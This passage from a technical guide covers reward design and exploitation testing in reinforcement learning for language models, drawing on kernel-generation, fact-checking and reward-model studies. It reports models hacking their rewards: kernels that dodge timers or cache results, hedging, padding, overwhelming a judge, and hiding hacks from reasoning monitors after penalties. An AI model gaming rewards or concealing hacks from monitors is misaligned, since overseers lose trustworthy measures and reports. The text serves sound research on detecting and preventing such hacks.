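| 0.8 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −1.53 |

Li and colleagues describe clipping the rewards and then normalising them within the group, as in the fourth column. In this example, the normalisation cancels the effect of the clipping. A fixed cap at a 1.5-fold speed-up would have had the effect they intended, giving the fastest legitimate kernel a positive advantage and the false result only a slightly larger one.

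The case is realistic because in Li and colleagues' first runs, 82 of 250 generated kernels moved work onto extra processing streams that the timer did not measure, producing an apparent 18-fold overall speed-up. Li and colleagues fixed the timer so that it waited for every stream, and added a model that inspects sudden jumps in reward (see the next section). Their comparison of training variants doesn't include one without the clip, so the clip's effect is unknown.

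They also round measured speed-ups towards 1, so that 1.118 counts as 1.11 and 0.992 as 1.00. That stops the policy from earning reward for the smallest timing errors.

### A fixed cap on speed

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, cap the speed-up itself. Their kernels for AMD processors earn 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct output and, for a speed-up $s$ of at least 1, a bonus of

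$$\min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\big)$$

The bonus is 0.01 at a speed-up of 1.1, 0.375 at 2 and 1.5 at 4, where it stops growing. A false 18-fold speed-up would earn a total of 2.9, compared with 7.9 without the cap.

Below the cap, this curve is the opposite of PAR's. It is almost flat near a speed-up of 1, where timing noise could easily be mistaken for progress, and the reward rises three times as much from 2 to 4 as from 1 to 2. The steep part can push a policy toward approaches that fail more often. Suppose failed kernels still compile. An approach that always produces a correct kernel with a twofold speed-up gets a reward of 1.775. An approach that aims for a fourfold speed-up gets a higher average reward if it is correct more than 55% of the time. Without the cap, an approach that reached a 16-fold speed-up would need to be correct only 20% of the time.

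Liu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the cap keeps its effect. They describe the cap as a safeguard rather than a tuned setting, because speed-ups during training were usually well below fourfold, and they report that results depended little on its exact value. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct kernels on the TritonBench-G benchmark from 10.3% to 33.2%, but most of that gain must come from parts of the training other than the cap.

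### Milestones instead of measured speed

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) round a correct kernel's speed-up to one of three scores. An incorrect kernel scores −1. A correct one scores 1, rising to 2 if it takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also takes over 5% less time than torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. On the 250 tasks of KernelBench, they compared this reward with one equal to the measured speed-up over torch.compile, also with −1 for an incorrect kernel.

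| Result | Milestones | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Kernels faster than torch.compile | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Speed-up over torch.compile (geometric mean) | 2.11 | 1.25 |

The last row is surprising because the milestone reward is the same for a kernel twice as fast as torch.compile as for one 6% faster. Dai and colleagues explain that some operations have much more room for speed-up than others, so the measured ratio favours the easy ones. Improving an easy kernel from a 10-fold to a 12-fold speed-up adds 2 to the measured reward. Improving a difficult one from slightly slower than torch.compile to 10% faster adds only about 0.15, but can raise the milestone reward from 2 to 3.

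The runs used PPO, so the critic also had to predict rewards on very different scales. Group-relative training rescales rewards for each prompt, which might reduce the benefit of milestones. The comparison seems to use one run per reward, but a difference of 36 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

The 5% margin keeps a kernel that is no faster than the baseline from earning a milestone through a small timing error. Noise still affects results at the new threshold, where a kernel that truly saves 5% will pass in about half of its measurements.

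### Why perfect ranking is not enough

Viswanathan and colleagues give a theoretical case for rounding learned scores. They distinguish discriminative ability (the better of two answers gets the higher score) from specificity (two equally good answers get the same score). On the Wimbledon question, a second reward model, ArmoRM, scored 58.3% on discriminative ability and 18.7% on specificity, both worse than Skywork V1.

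In their model, each answer belongs to a class of equally good answers. The average scores of neighbouring classes differ by $s$, and each answer's score is its class average plus a random error drawn uniformly from between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The classes' score ranges therefore don't overlap, so a better answer always scores higher than a worse one.

Now treat two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, measured in units of $s$. The errors of two equally good answers differ by more than $\epsilon$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$. An answer from the next class up fails to win by more than $\epsilon$ with probability $\epsilon^2/2$. This gives

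$$\text{specificity} = 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 = \epsilon(2-\epsilon), \qquad \text{discriminative ability} = 1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}$$

| Treatment of the scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, no tolerance | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw, tolerance 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| Raw, tolerance 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Raw, tolerance 0.9 | 59.5% | 99% | 79% |
| Rounded, with the cut halfway between two classes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

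The average for raw scores is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon - \tfrac34\epsilon^2$. The best tolerance, $\epsilon = 2/3$, gives 5/6, whereas a well-placed cut achieves 100%. Standard training uses no tolerance, so the first row describes it best.

If the cut lies a distance $\delta$ from a class's average, in units of $s$, two equally good answers in that class get different rewards with probability $\tfrac12 - 2\delta^2$, or never if $\delta$ is at least one half. When the cut is at the average, half of the pairs in that class get different rewards.

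Real errors can also be larger than $s/2$, and rounding then turns many correct comparisons into ties, along with most of the wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues repeat the analysis with Gaussian errors and two classes. When the class averages are two standard deviations apart, raw scores rank 92% of unequal pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. After rounding at the midpoint, 71% are ranked correctly, 2.5% are ranked wrongly and the rest tie. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of the two measures still improves at every tolerance below 1, but this average weights both measures equally, which may not suit every task.

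### Finding the levels without labels

In practice, nobody knows where the classes lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers, with a method they call *reward clustering*:

1. The reward model scores each answer, then scores it four more times with 2% dropout. The spread of these scores gives an estimate of the score's uncertainty.
2. For every pair of answers, the trainer calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a set amount $\Delta$, assuming Gaussian errors.
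3. The trainer merges answers into clusters as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above a threshold $p^*$.
4. The clusters get whole-number rewards in order of their average scores.

The settings were $\Delta = 10$ points and $p^* = 0.8$ for the two Skywork reward models, 5 and 0.6 for GRM, and 0.08 and 0.8 for ArmoRM, whose scores cover a much narrower range. These values were chosen on just 13 handwritten prompts. Clustering made training about 15% slower.

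Clustering removes small false differences between scores, but it can't fix a large error, and it can hide a true difference that the raw scores showed. The Wimbledon scores include Djokovic (−1.3), the women's doubles winners Barbora Strýcová (−1.7) and Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2), the men's doubles winners Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4) and Farah (−19.3), and two players who did not win, Sock (−18.8) and Martina Hingis (−21.9). With a dropout spread of 1 point per score, the Skywork settings produce two clusters. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh tie, as they should. Cabal and Farah stay below the other winners and tie with Sock and Hingis, although Cabal's raw score was higher than both of theirs.

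On the part of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, in which prompts can have several equally good answers, clustering traded one measure for the other:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Specificity, raw → clustered | Average, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% |
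| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% |

Averaging the four dropout scores (see the previous section) didn't improve on the raw score for any of the four models. Clustering lowered the benchmark's own score for all four, for example from 80.2% to 69.8% for Skywork V1, partly because a tie between a good and a bad answer counts as an error in that score. The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain, because an appendix table lists a clustered average of 70.9% with the default four dropout passes, practically the same as the raw score.

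### A hedging habit that clipping made worse

Better measurements on a benchmark don't guarantee a better policy, so Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. They trained it on pairs of answers to precise instructions. In most pairs, only the preferred answer followed the instruction. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another.

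With 20% hedging pairs, the policy trained on raw scores got better at following instructions at first, but then filled its answers with hedging words and followed instructions less well. With 10%, the decline was milder. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and stayed accurate in both versions. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well in the 10% version but very badly in the 20% version. These results come from three runs per setting.

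Limiting the score can backfire. Suppose following the instruction adds 10 points to an answer's score and hedging adds 3.

| Answer | Raw score | Cap at 10 | Cap at 3 | Rounded at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 13 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct, plain | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong, hedged | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cap removes every difference above it, whether real or false. A cap at 10 removes the bonus for hedging a correct answer but keeps it for wrong ones. A cap at 3 is worse than no cap, because a hedged wrong answer then scores as much as a correct one. Rounding removes only the differences within a level. In this example, any cut between 3 and 10 separates right answers from wrong ones. If the hedging bonus grew to 12 points, a hedged wrong answer would outscore a plain correct one, and no cut would separate right from wrong.

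### Twenty-four training comparisons

In the broader test, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of eight answers. They compared raw and clustered scores at two strengths of KL penalty on three benchmarks, for a total of 24 comparisons, each with three runs per type of score. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and they count the other 14 as no worse.

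One standard deviation over three runs is a lenient standard in both directions, as the results on MATH show. The untrained model scores 47.2%.

| Reward model | KL coefficient 0.01, raw → clustered | KL coefficient 0.05, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% → 49.6% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% → 45.9% | 48.5% → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% → 38.0% | 20.8% → 45.1% |

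The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% counts as no worse because one of the three runs failed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. In that run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Clustering didn't prevent this failure, but it may not have caused it, since some runs on raw scores failed in the same way.

Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, the reward model that did the most damage, but the policy still ended below the untrained model. For the other three reward models, a stronger KL penalty with raw scores beat clustering with the weaker penalty (48.5% against 45.9% for GRM, for instance). The stronger penalty is therefore the better option to try first, since it also needs no extra scoring.

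All the policies started from the same model and used the same group-relative training algorithm. The theory also assumes that every class has the same amount of error, which Viswanathan and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They warn that rounding may slow learning and lower a model's peak ability. If the policy's best available improvement is smaller than $\Delta$, the improved answer ties with the old one and gets no extra reward.

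### Checking facts with a yes or a no

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares a graded reward with a pass/fail one for reducing false statements. The graded reward, VeriScore, is the share of an answer's factual claims that retrieved documents support. The pass/fail reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the documents, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first two rows are error rates, so lower is better.

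| Measure | Untrained | VeriScore | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6% | 59.6% | 62.2% |

The VeriScore reward reduced errors but made the answers less useful. The policy learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace details with safe generalities. Under the pass/fail reward, biographies had fewer than half as many claims as before (13.6 instead of 30.0) but almost as many correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8).

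Rounding alone doesn't explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, the answers still became less useful. That threshold accepts an answer in which half the claims lack support, so it doesn't match any standard a reader would apply. In a closer comparison, the same language model acted as the judge but gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no. The policy then exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. The useful reward combined a check of the whole answer with a threshold that had a clear meaning.

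The policy can also exploit the pass/fail reward by making fewer claims. If each claim is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. An answer that says "I don't know" always passes. In one test with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy shortened its answers until they were uninformative, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. An informative answer never earns a higher reward than an empty one, so only the KL penalty keeps the policy's answers informative.

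### When to add levels and when to remove them

This evidence for rounding seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' result that higher reward variance speeds up learning. Viswanathan and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing reward variance between better and worse answers, which helps the policy, from variance among equally good answers, which misleads it.

Their model with evenly spread errors makes it possible to calculate the two parts. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers belong to the better of two classes, the total variance of the scores is

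$$p(1-p)\,s^2 + \frac{s^2}{12}$$

The first term comes from real differences in quality and the second from error. Error makes up 25% of the variance when half the answers are good, 48% when 10% are good, and 89% when 1% are good. A learned score is therefore least reliable on hard prompts, where a designer most wants a graded signal. In a group where all the answers are equally bad, all the variance is error, and group-relative training scales it up to a full-sized update. If rounding gives every answer in such a group the same score, the group leaves the policy unchanged.

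Failures can still receive different scores. A pass/fail reward treats every failure as equally bad, but in the RefineRL experiments, crediting programs for the tests they passed before their first failure raised the share of complete solutions. Scoring failures differently can help if the scores show how close an output is to a success that training can reach. For example, a missed click's distance from its target shows this, but the number of hedging words in a wrong answer doesn't.

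Among successful outputs, the ones the designer values more should score higher. A kernel that runs twice as fast as another on the same task is better, so AMDKernelVault's graded bonus makes sense. Comparing speed-ups across tasks is less meaningful, because a 10% gain on a difficult operation may take more skill than a tenfold gain on an easy one. The milestones in CUDA Agent remove most of this misleading difference in scores between tasks.

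To choose between these options, a designer can sample answers from the current policy and ask a reliable judge to sort them into groups of equal quality. The scores can then be compared with the judge's groups:

- If the gaps between groups are much larger than the spread within them, rounding gains little and the raw score is adequate.
- If the spread within groups is nearly as large as the gaps, rounding should help, with the cuts placed between the groups.
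- If the score agrees with the judge up to some level and not beyond it, a cap at that level is the better choice. It must be fixed in the score's own units.
- If the spread is larger than the gaps, neither method will recover the right order, and the reward model needs retraining or replacing.

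## Testing for exploitation before and during training

A training run scores hundreds of thousands of outputs and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, so it also works as a search for flaws in the reward. A trainer can run a smaller search of the same kind beforehand. The smaller search won't find every flaw, so the trainer also has to measure the exact reward, or the best available substitute, throughout training.

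### Scoring worthless answers

The cheapest test needs no policy. The designer writes outputs that nobody would want and scores them with the smoothed reward.

| Handmade output | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty output | Credit for not crashing |
| A constant, such as "0" or "YES" | Credit for printing something, or for tests that a guess can pass |
| A copy of the reference solution, or hard-coded public examples | A verifier that compares results and ignores how the program got them |
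| One true statement repeated 20 times | Step ratings that add up |
| A correct answer padded with irrelevant facts | Credit for length or for the number of points covered |
| Tangled code pasted into a text field | A judge that loses track of what it is grading |

The last row comes from *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent benchmark whose verifier also served as a training reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the language model judge and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped the hack.

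A worthless output is an exploit if it scores higher than the average honest attempt at the same prompt, because group-relative training will then reinforce it. Scores have to be compared prompt by prompt. In the date-sorting task, a program that returns its input unchanged might pass three of the ten tests, because those lists are already in order, and earn 0.3. The program is harmless if honest attempts average 0.6. On a harder sorting problem where they average 0.2, the same program earning 0.3 would be an exploit, and an average over all prompts would hide it.

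The verifier needs testing too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing it, or feeding it large numbers of automatically generated odd inputs. In controlled tests on maths, tool calls and code, simple search methods found outputs that exploited realistic verifier bugs, earning high reward despite low correctness. The paper also suggests running a permissive and a strict version of the verifier on the same outputs and reading the cases where they disagree. It advises reporting false positives together with the acceptance rate, since a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives. *Gaia2* instead started from correct solutions, made changes known to either preserve or break them, and checked whether the verdict changed when it should.

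### Searching for high scorers

The next step is to sample a few thousand answers from the starting policy and read those with the highest smoothed reward. The $3/p$ rule for rare successes also applies to exploits, so sampling about 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

Training can produce exploits that a search of 3,000 samples would probably miss. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight attempts per prompt produces 512,000 outputs. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear about five times in that run, but the search would have only a 3% chance of finding it.

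The starting policy's samples can also make a reward look better than it is. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines hacking relative to a reference policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind. Hacking occurs when the proxy reward correlates with the true reward on that behaviour, but maximising the proxy leads to a policy with lower true reward than the reference. By this definition, a good correlation on familiar outputs is expected before a hack. A short, disposable training run on the smoothed reward with no KL penalty would move the policy away from its starting behaviour and so test the reward on less familiar outputs.

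Li and colleagues, who trained a model to write GPU kernels, say that hacks can't be anticipated and only come to light during training. That is too pessimistic for some of their own cases. For example, one hack made the kernel faster by shrinking the task's batch size, which a designer could have tried by hand. Other hacks were much less obvious.

### What to plot during training

The most important plot shows the smoothed reward beside the exact reward on held-out problems, because the training score alone can be badly misleading. Verma trained a search agent on a sum of five terms: a word-overlap score for the answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and the agent used retrieved text in about 88% of cases, but its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen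 to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. Around step 1,300, its outputs grew until they hit the length limit and training collapsed. Doubling the limit delayed the collapse by only about 100 steps.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why the training reward alone can't reveal exploitation. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are hacks, the true success rate is $p(1-q)$. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 65%. The true success rate then falls from 28% to 24.5%. The same record of accepted and rejected answers fits many histories of $q$, and only an outside check can distinguish them.

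Each component of the reward should have its own curve, since a combined curve would have hidden the hack in the Lua experiment. A histogram of scores helps with rewards that have a threshold. The example below uses the $k/10$ reward and assumes that programs passing eight or fewer tests pass four on average.

| Tests passed | At the start | Later, healthy run | Later, exploited run |
|---|---|---|---|
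| 10 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 8 or fewer | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Average smoothed reward | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The exploited run has the higher training reward. The sign of exploitation is that many of its programs pass only nine tests, while the share that pass ten stays the same.

Held-out scores don't reveal flaws that the smoothed reward shares with the exact one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model explained decisions by citing the features behind them, and the reward checked whether the cited features were sufficient. Training on the exact version of this reward raised the held-out score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs, but it also inflated the number of features cited, to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient, and one explanation from late in training listed eight features when three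 were enough. Plots of answer length, number of claims and number of tool calls can reveal this kind of padding under any reward.

### How many held-out problems

Suppose the pass rate seems to have dropped from 25% to 20%. If each checkpoint answers its own random set of $n$ problems, the drop reaches 95% significance when

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{3.84 \times (0.1875 + 0.16)}{0.05^2} \approx 530$$

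This is a bare minimum. If the true rates are 25% and 20%, the measured gap will be smaller than 5 points about half the time, and the test will miss the decline. Detecting it reliably takes more problems.

Testing both checkpoints on the same problems reduces the number needed, because problems whose outcome doesn't change add no noise. The second row below assumes that 10% of problems go from pass to fail and 5% from fail to pass.

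| Problems per checkpoint | Bare 95% result | 80% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems | 530 | 1,090 | 1,460 |
| Same problems | 230 | 460 | 620 |

Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of ±16 points. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two datasets, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when measured on 500 questions each. Some of this drop is to be expected, because the checkpoint that scores best on a noisy test is often the luckiest one. The earlier drop from 26.8% to 19.9% could also be noise. It would be only 1.7 standard errors if measured on 36 questions from each of six datasets, although the collapse that followed makes a real decline more likely.

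Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of 20 checkpoints had an independent 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, 40% of healthy runs would show at least one. Repeating the test on fresh problems before acting removes most of them.

These calculations don't account for differences between training runs, so the trainer has to repeat the training to compare two rewards. Verma calculates that if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per reward, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99.

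### When no exact reward exists

For essays or medical advice, the closest substitute for an exact reward is a stronger judge that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) began by measuring how often possible training judges agreed with the majority vote of a reference panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 76% to 82% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply on medical and science questions, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

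The agreement figures come from the starting model's answers, so they are weak evidence about answers that training has pushed toward the judge's mistakes. The trainer should therefore measure agreement again at later checkpoints. The second judge should come from a different model family where possible, because related judges may make the same mistakes.

A more expensive judge can still be affordable if it scores only a small share of outputs. One that costs 20 times as much per output as the training judge, like the one in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, adds 40% to the grading bill if it scores 2% of outputs.

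People should also read the highest-scoring outputs and, separately, a random sample. The highest-scoring outputs are the best place to discover a new hack, but only the random sample shows how common it is. If a reader finds no hacks in 60 random outputs, the true rate is probably below 5%, and if they find none in 300, it is probably below 1%. In simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* found that fewer hacks remained at the end of training when an audit covered more of the initial ones.

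### A checking model for sudden leaps

Reading every kernel's code is impossible, so Li and colleagues check a kernel only when its reward jumps sharply. A separate model then reads the code and judges whether it exploits the scoring, with the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks as reference. The system adds each newly detected hack to the database.

Besides the extra processing streams and the shrunken batch sizes, the hacks included a kernel that cached its results by memory address and returned an old result when an address came up again. Some of these old results passed the correctness test because it tolerated small differences. Another kernel returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the correctness test read it, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users reported the second hack, which suggests the team's own checks had missed it. Li and colleagues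 then required every output to be an ordinary tensor with memory already allocated.

They also retimed a kernel on a second GPU if its speed-up was above threefold or more than double the previous best, and accepted the result only if the two timings agreed within 10%. This catches hardware glitches, but it wouldn't catch a kernel that exploits the timer in the same way on every machine.

A leap in reward doesn't prove cheating. One kernel became 64 times faster by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a much smaller calculation that gives the same answer. A checker that runs only after leaps will also miss slow hacks, such as answers that become slightly longer at every step, so it should examine some outputs at random too. Li and colleagues include the checker in every training variant they compare, so its contribution is unknown.

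### Keeping the detector out of the reward

Reasoning models often write out their plans, which gives a monitor more evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o, with just a prompt, could very effectively detect reward hacking in coding tasks during the training of a frontier reasoning model. It did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

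A model's failure to mention cheating is only weak evidence that it isn't exploiting its reward. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, GPT-OSS and Kimi both learned to hack their rewards reliably. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before doing so, but Kimi didn't.

Even when a detector works, giving every flagged output a reward of zero can strengthen the push toward hacks that it misses. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains two hacks that the detector catches, one that it misses and five failures that involve no hacking. Without the detector, all three hacks receive a reward of 1 and each has an advantage of +1.29. With it, only the missed hack receives a reward of 1, and its advantage roughly doubles to +2.65.

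*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally did something similar, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

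If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone counting hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is evidence that the penalty was the cause, but it comes from comparing only two runs.

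Repairing the verifier doesn't carry the same risk. After Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every stream, using extra streams no longer increased the reward, even if no one noticed them. A trainer who finds a hack should therefore fix the check it exploited, leave out the affected prompts until the check is fixed, and keep at least one detector that never influences the reward.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

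Some flaws have no obvious fix in code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair such a reward by learning a correction $g$ from comparisons and adding it to the original:

1. The trainer trains a policy on the current reward.
2. A person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller, and says which is better in each pair.
3. A neural network learns the correction $g$ so that the repaired reward agrees with all the comparisons so far.
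4. The trainer trains a new policy on the repaired reward and repeats the process.

Two extra penalties keep the correction small. The first keeps $g$ near zero for pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly, and keeps $g$ near zero for the better behaviour. In the earlier example, a walker earned 50 points for pacing back and forth and 20 for going to the goal. Comparisons alone would allow the network to raise the 20 or lower the 50. The second penalty favours lowering the 50, which removes the false reward without changing the rest of the reward.

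Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known hacks: traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes. Each result averages three runs. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the policy close to the reference, on all four tasks. In every task except traffic control, it had a statistically significant lead over each alternative in at least one round. It worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy. Removing the two extra penalties made training much less stable.

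The comparisons were simulated from the true reward, with some random errors. People would find them much harder to make, since one insulin record has 5,760 steps. With longer training on the repaired reward, performance held or improved in traffic control and pandemic response but eventually got worse in insulin dosing, so a repaired reward needs the same monitoring as the original. None of the four tasks involved a language model.

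### Responding to a hack

A flat reward is a poor reason to intervene. In Verma's runs, the reward curves trailed the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, however, the run should be stopped and its outputs read. The next step depends on the cause, and some options have better evidence than others.

| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stop near the held-out peak | *Rubric Dropout* runs peaked far above where they ended, but nobody chose the stopping point in advance |
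| Fix the verifier | Worked for particular hacks in *Gaia2* and CUDA-L1 |
| Pay extras only for correct answers | Better than a plain sum in Verma's search agent |
| Learn a correction from comparisons | Worked in four simulated tasks |
| Return to the exact reward | Worked on one family of Sun and colleagues' puzzles and failed on a harder one |
| Narrow the band | No direct test |
| Lower the credit | No direct test |

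The two untested options are the easiest to apply. Narrowing the band suits outputs that cluster just below a threshold and can still improve into successes. Lowering the credit makes a hack less attractive on average, but if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, it has little effect in groups where every attempt fails.

Verma argues that adjusting the weights in a sum only moves the hack elsewhere, and changes the form of the reward instead:

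$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F) \times (\text{extras})$$

Here $F$ is the answer's word-overlap score, from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for good search habits, and a perfect one earns 73% of the extras. Without this gate, the agent kept training but did worse. If nearly every answer is completely wrong, though, the extras add almost nothing and the reward signal is flat again. Penalties also apply only to answers that are at least partly right, so if the extras total less than about −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a completely wrong one.

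Returning to the exact reward eliminates undeserved reward altogether, but the policy must succeed often enough to learn from it. For half of all groups to contain a success, the pass rate must be about 8% with groups of eight and 4% with groups of sixteen. Sun and colleagues' successful run shows that a much lower rate can be enough, although training went through hundreds of steps with little visible progress.

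The exact reward must also still distinguish between answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a reward for the final decision alone gave no signal on 137 of 150 steps, because the model already got the decision right. The quality of its explanations hardly changed, from 0.731 to 0.714.

It is safer to start the final phase from the last checkpoint before the smoothed and exact rewards diverged, because a policy that has hacked its reward for a long time may have almost stopped trying to solve the task as intended. This requires saving checkpoints at least as often as the held-out tests are run.
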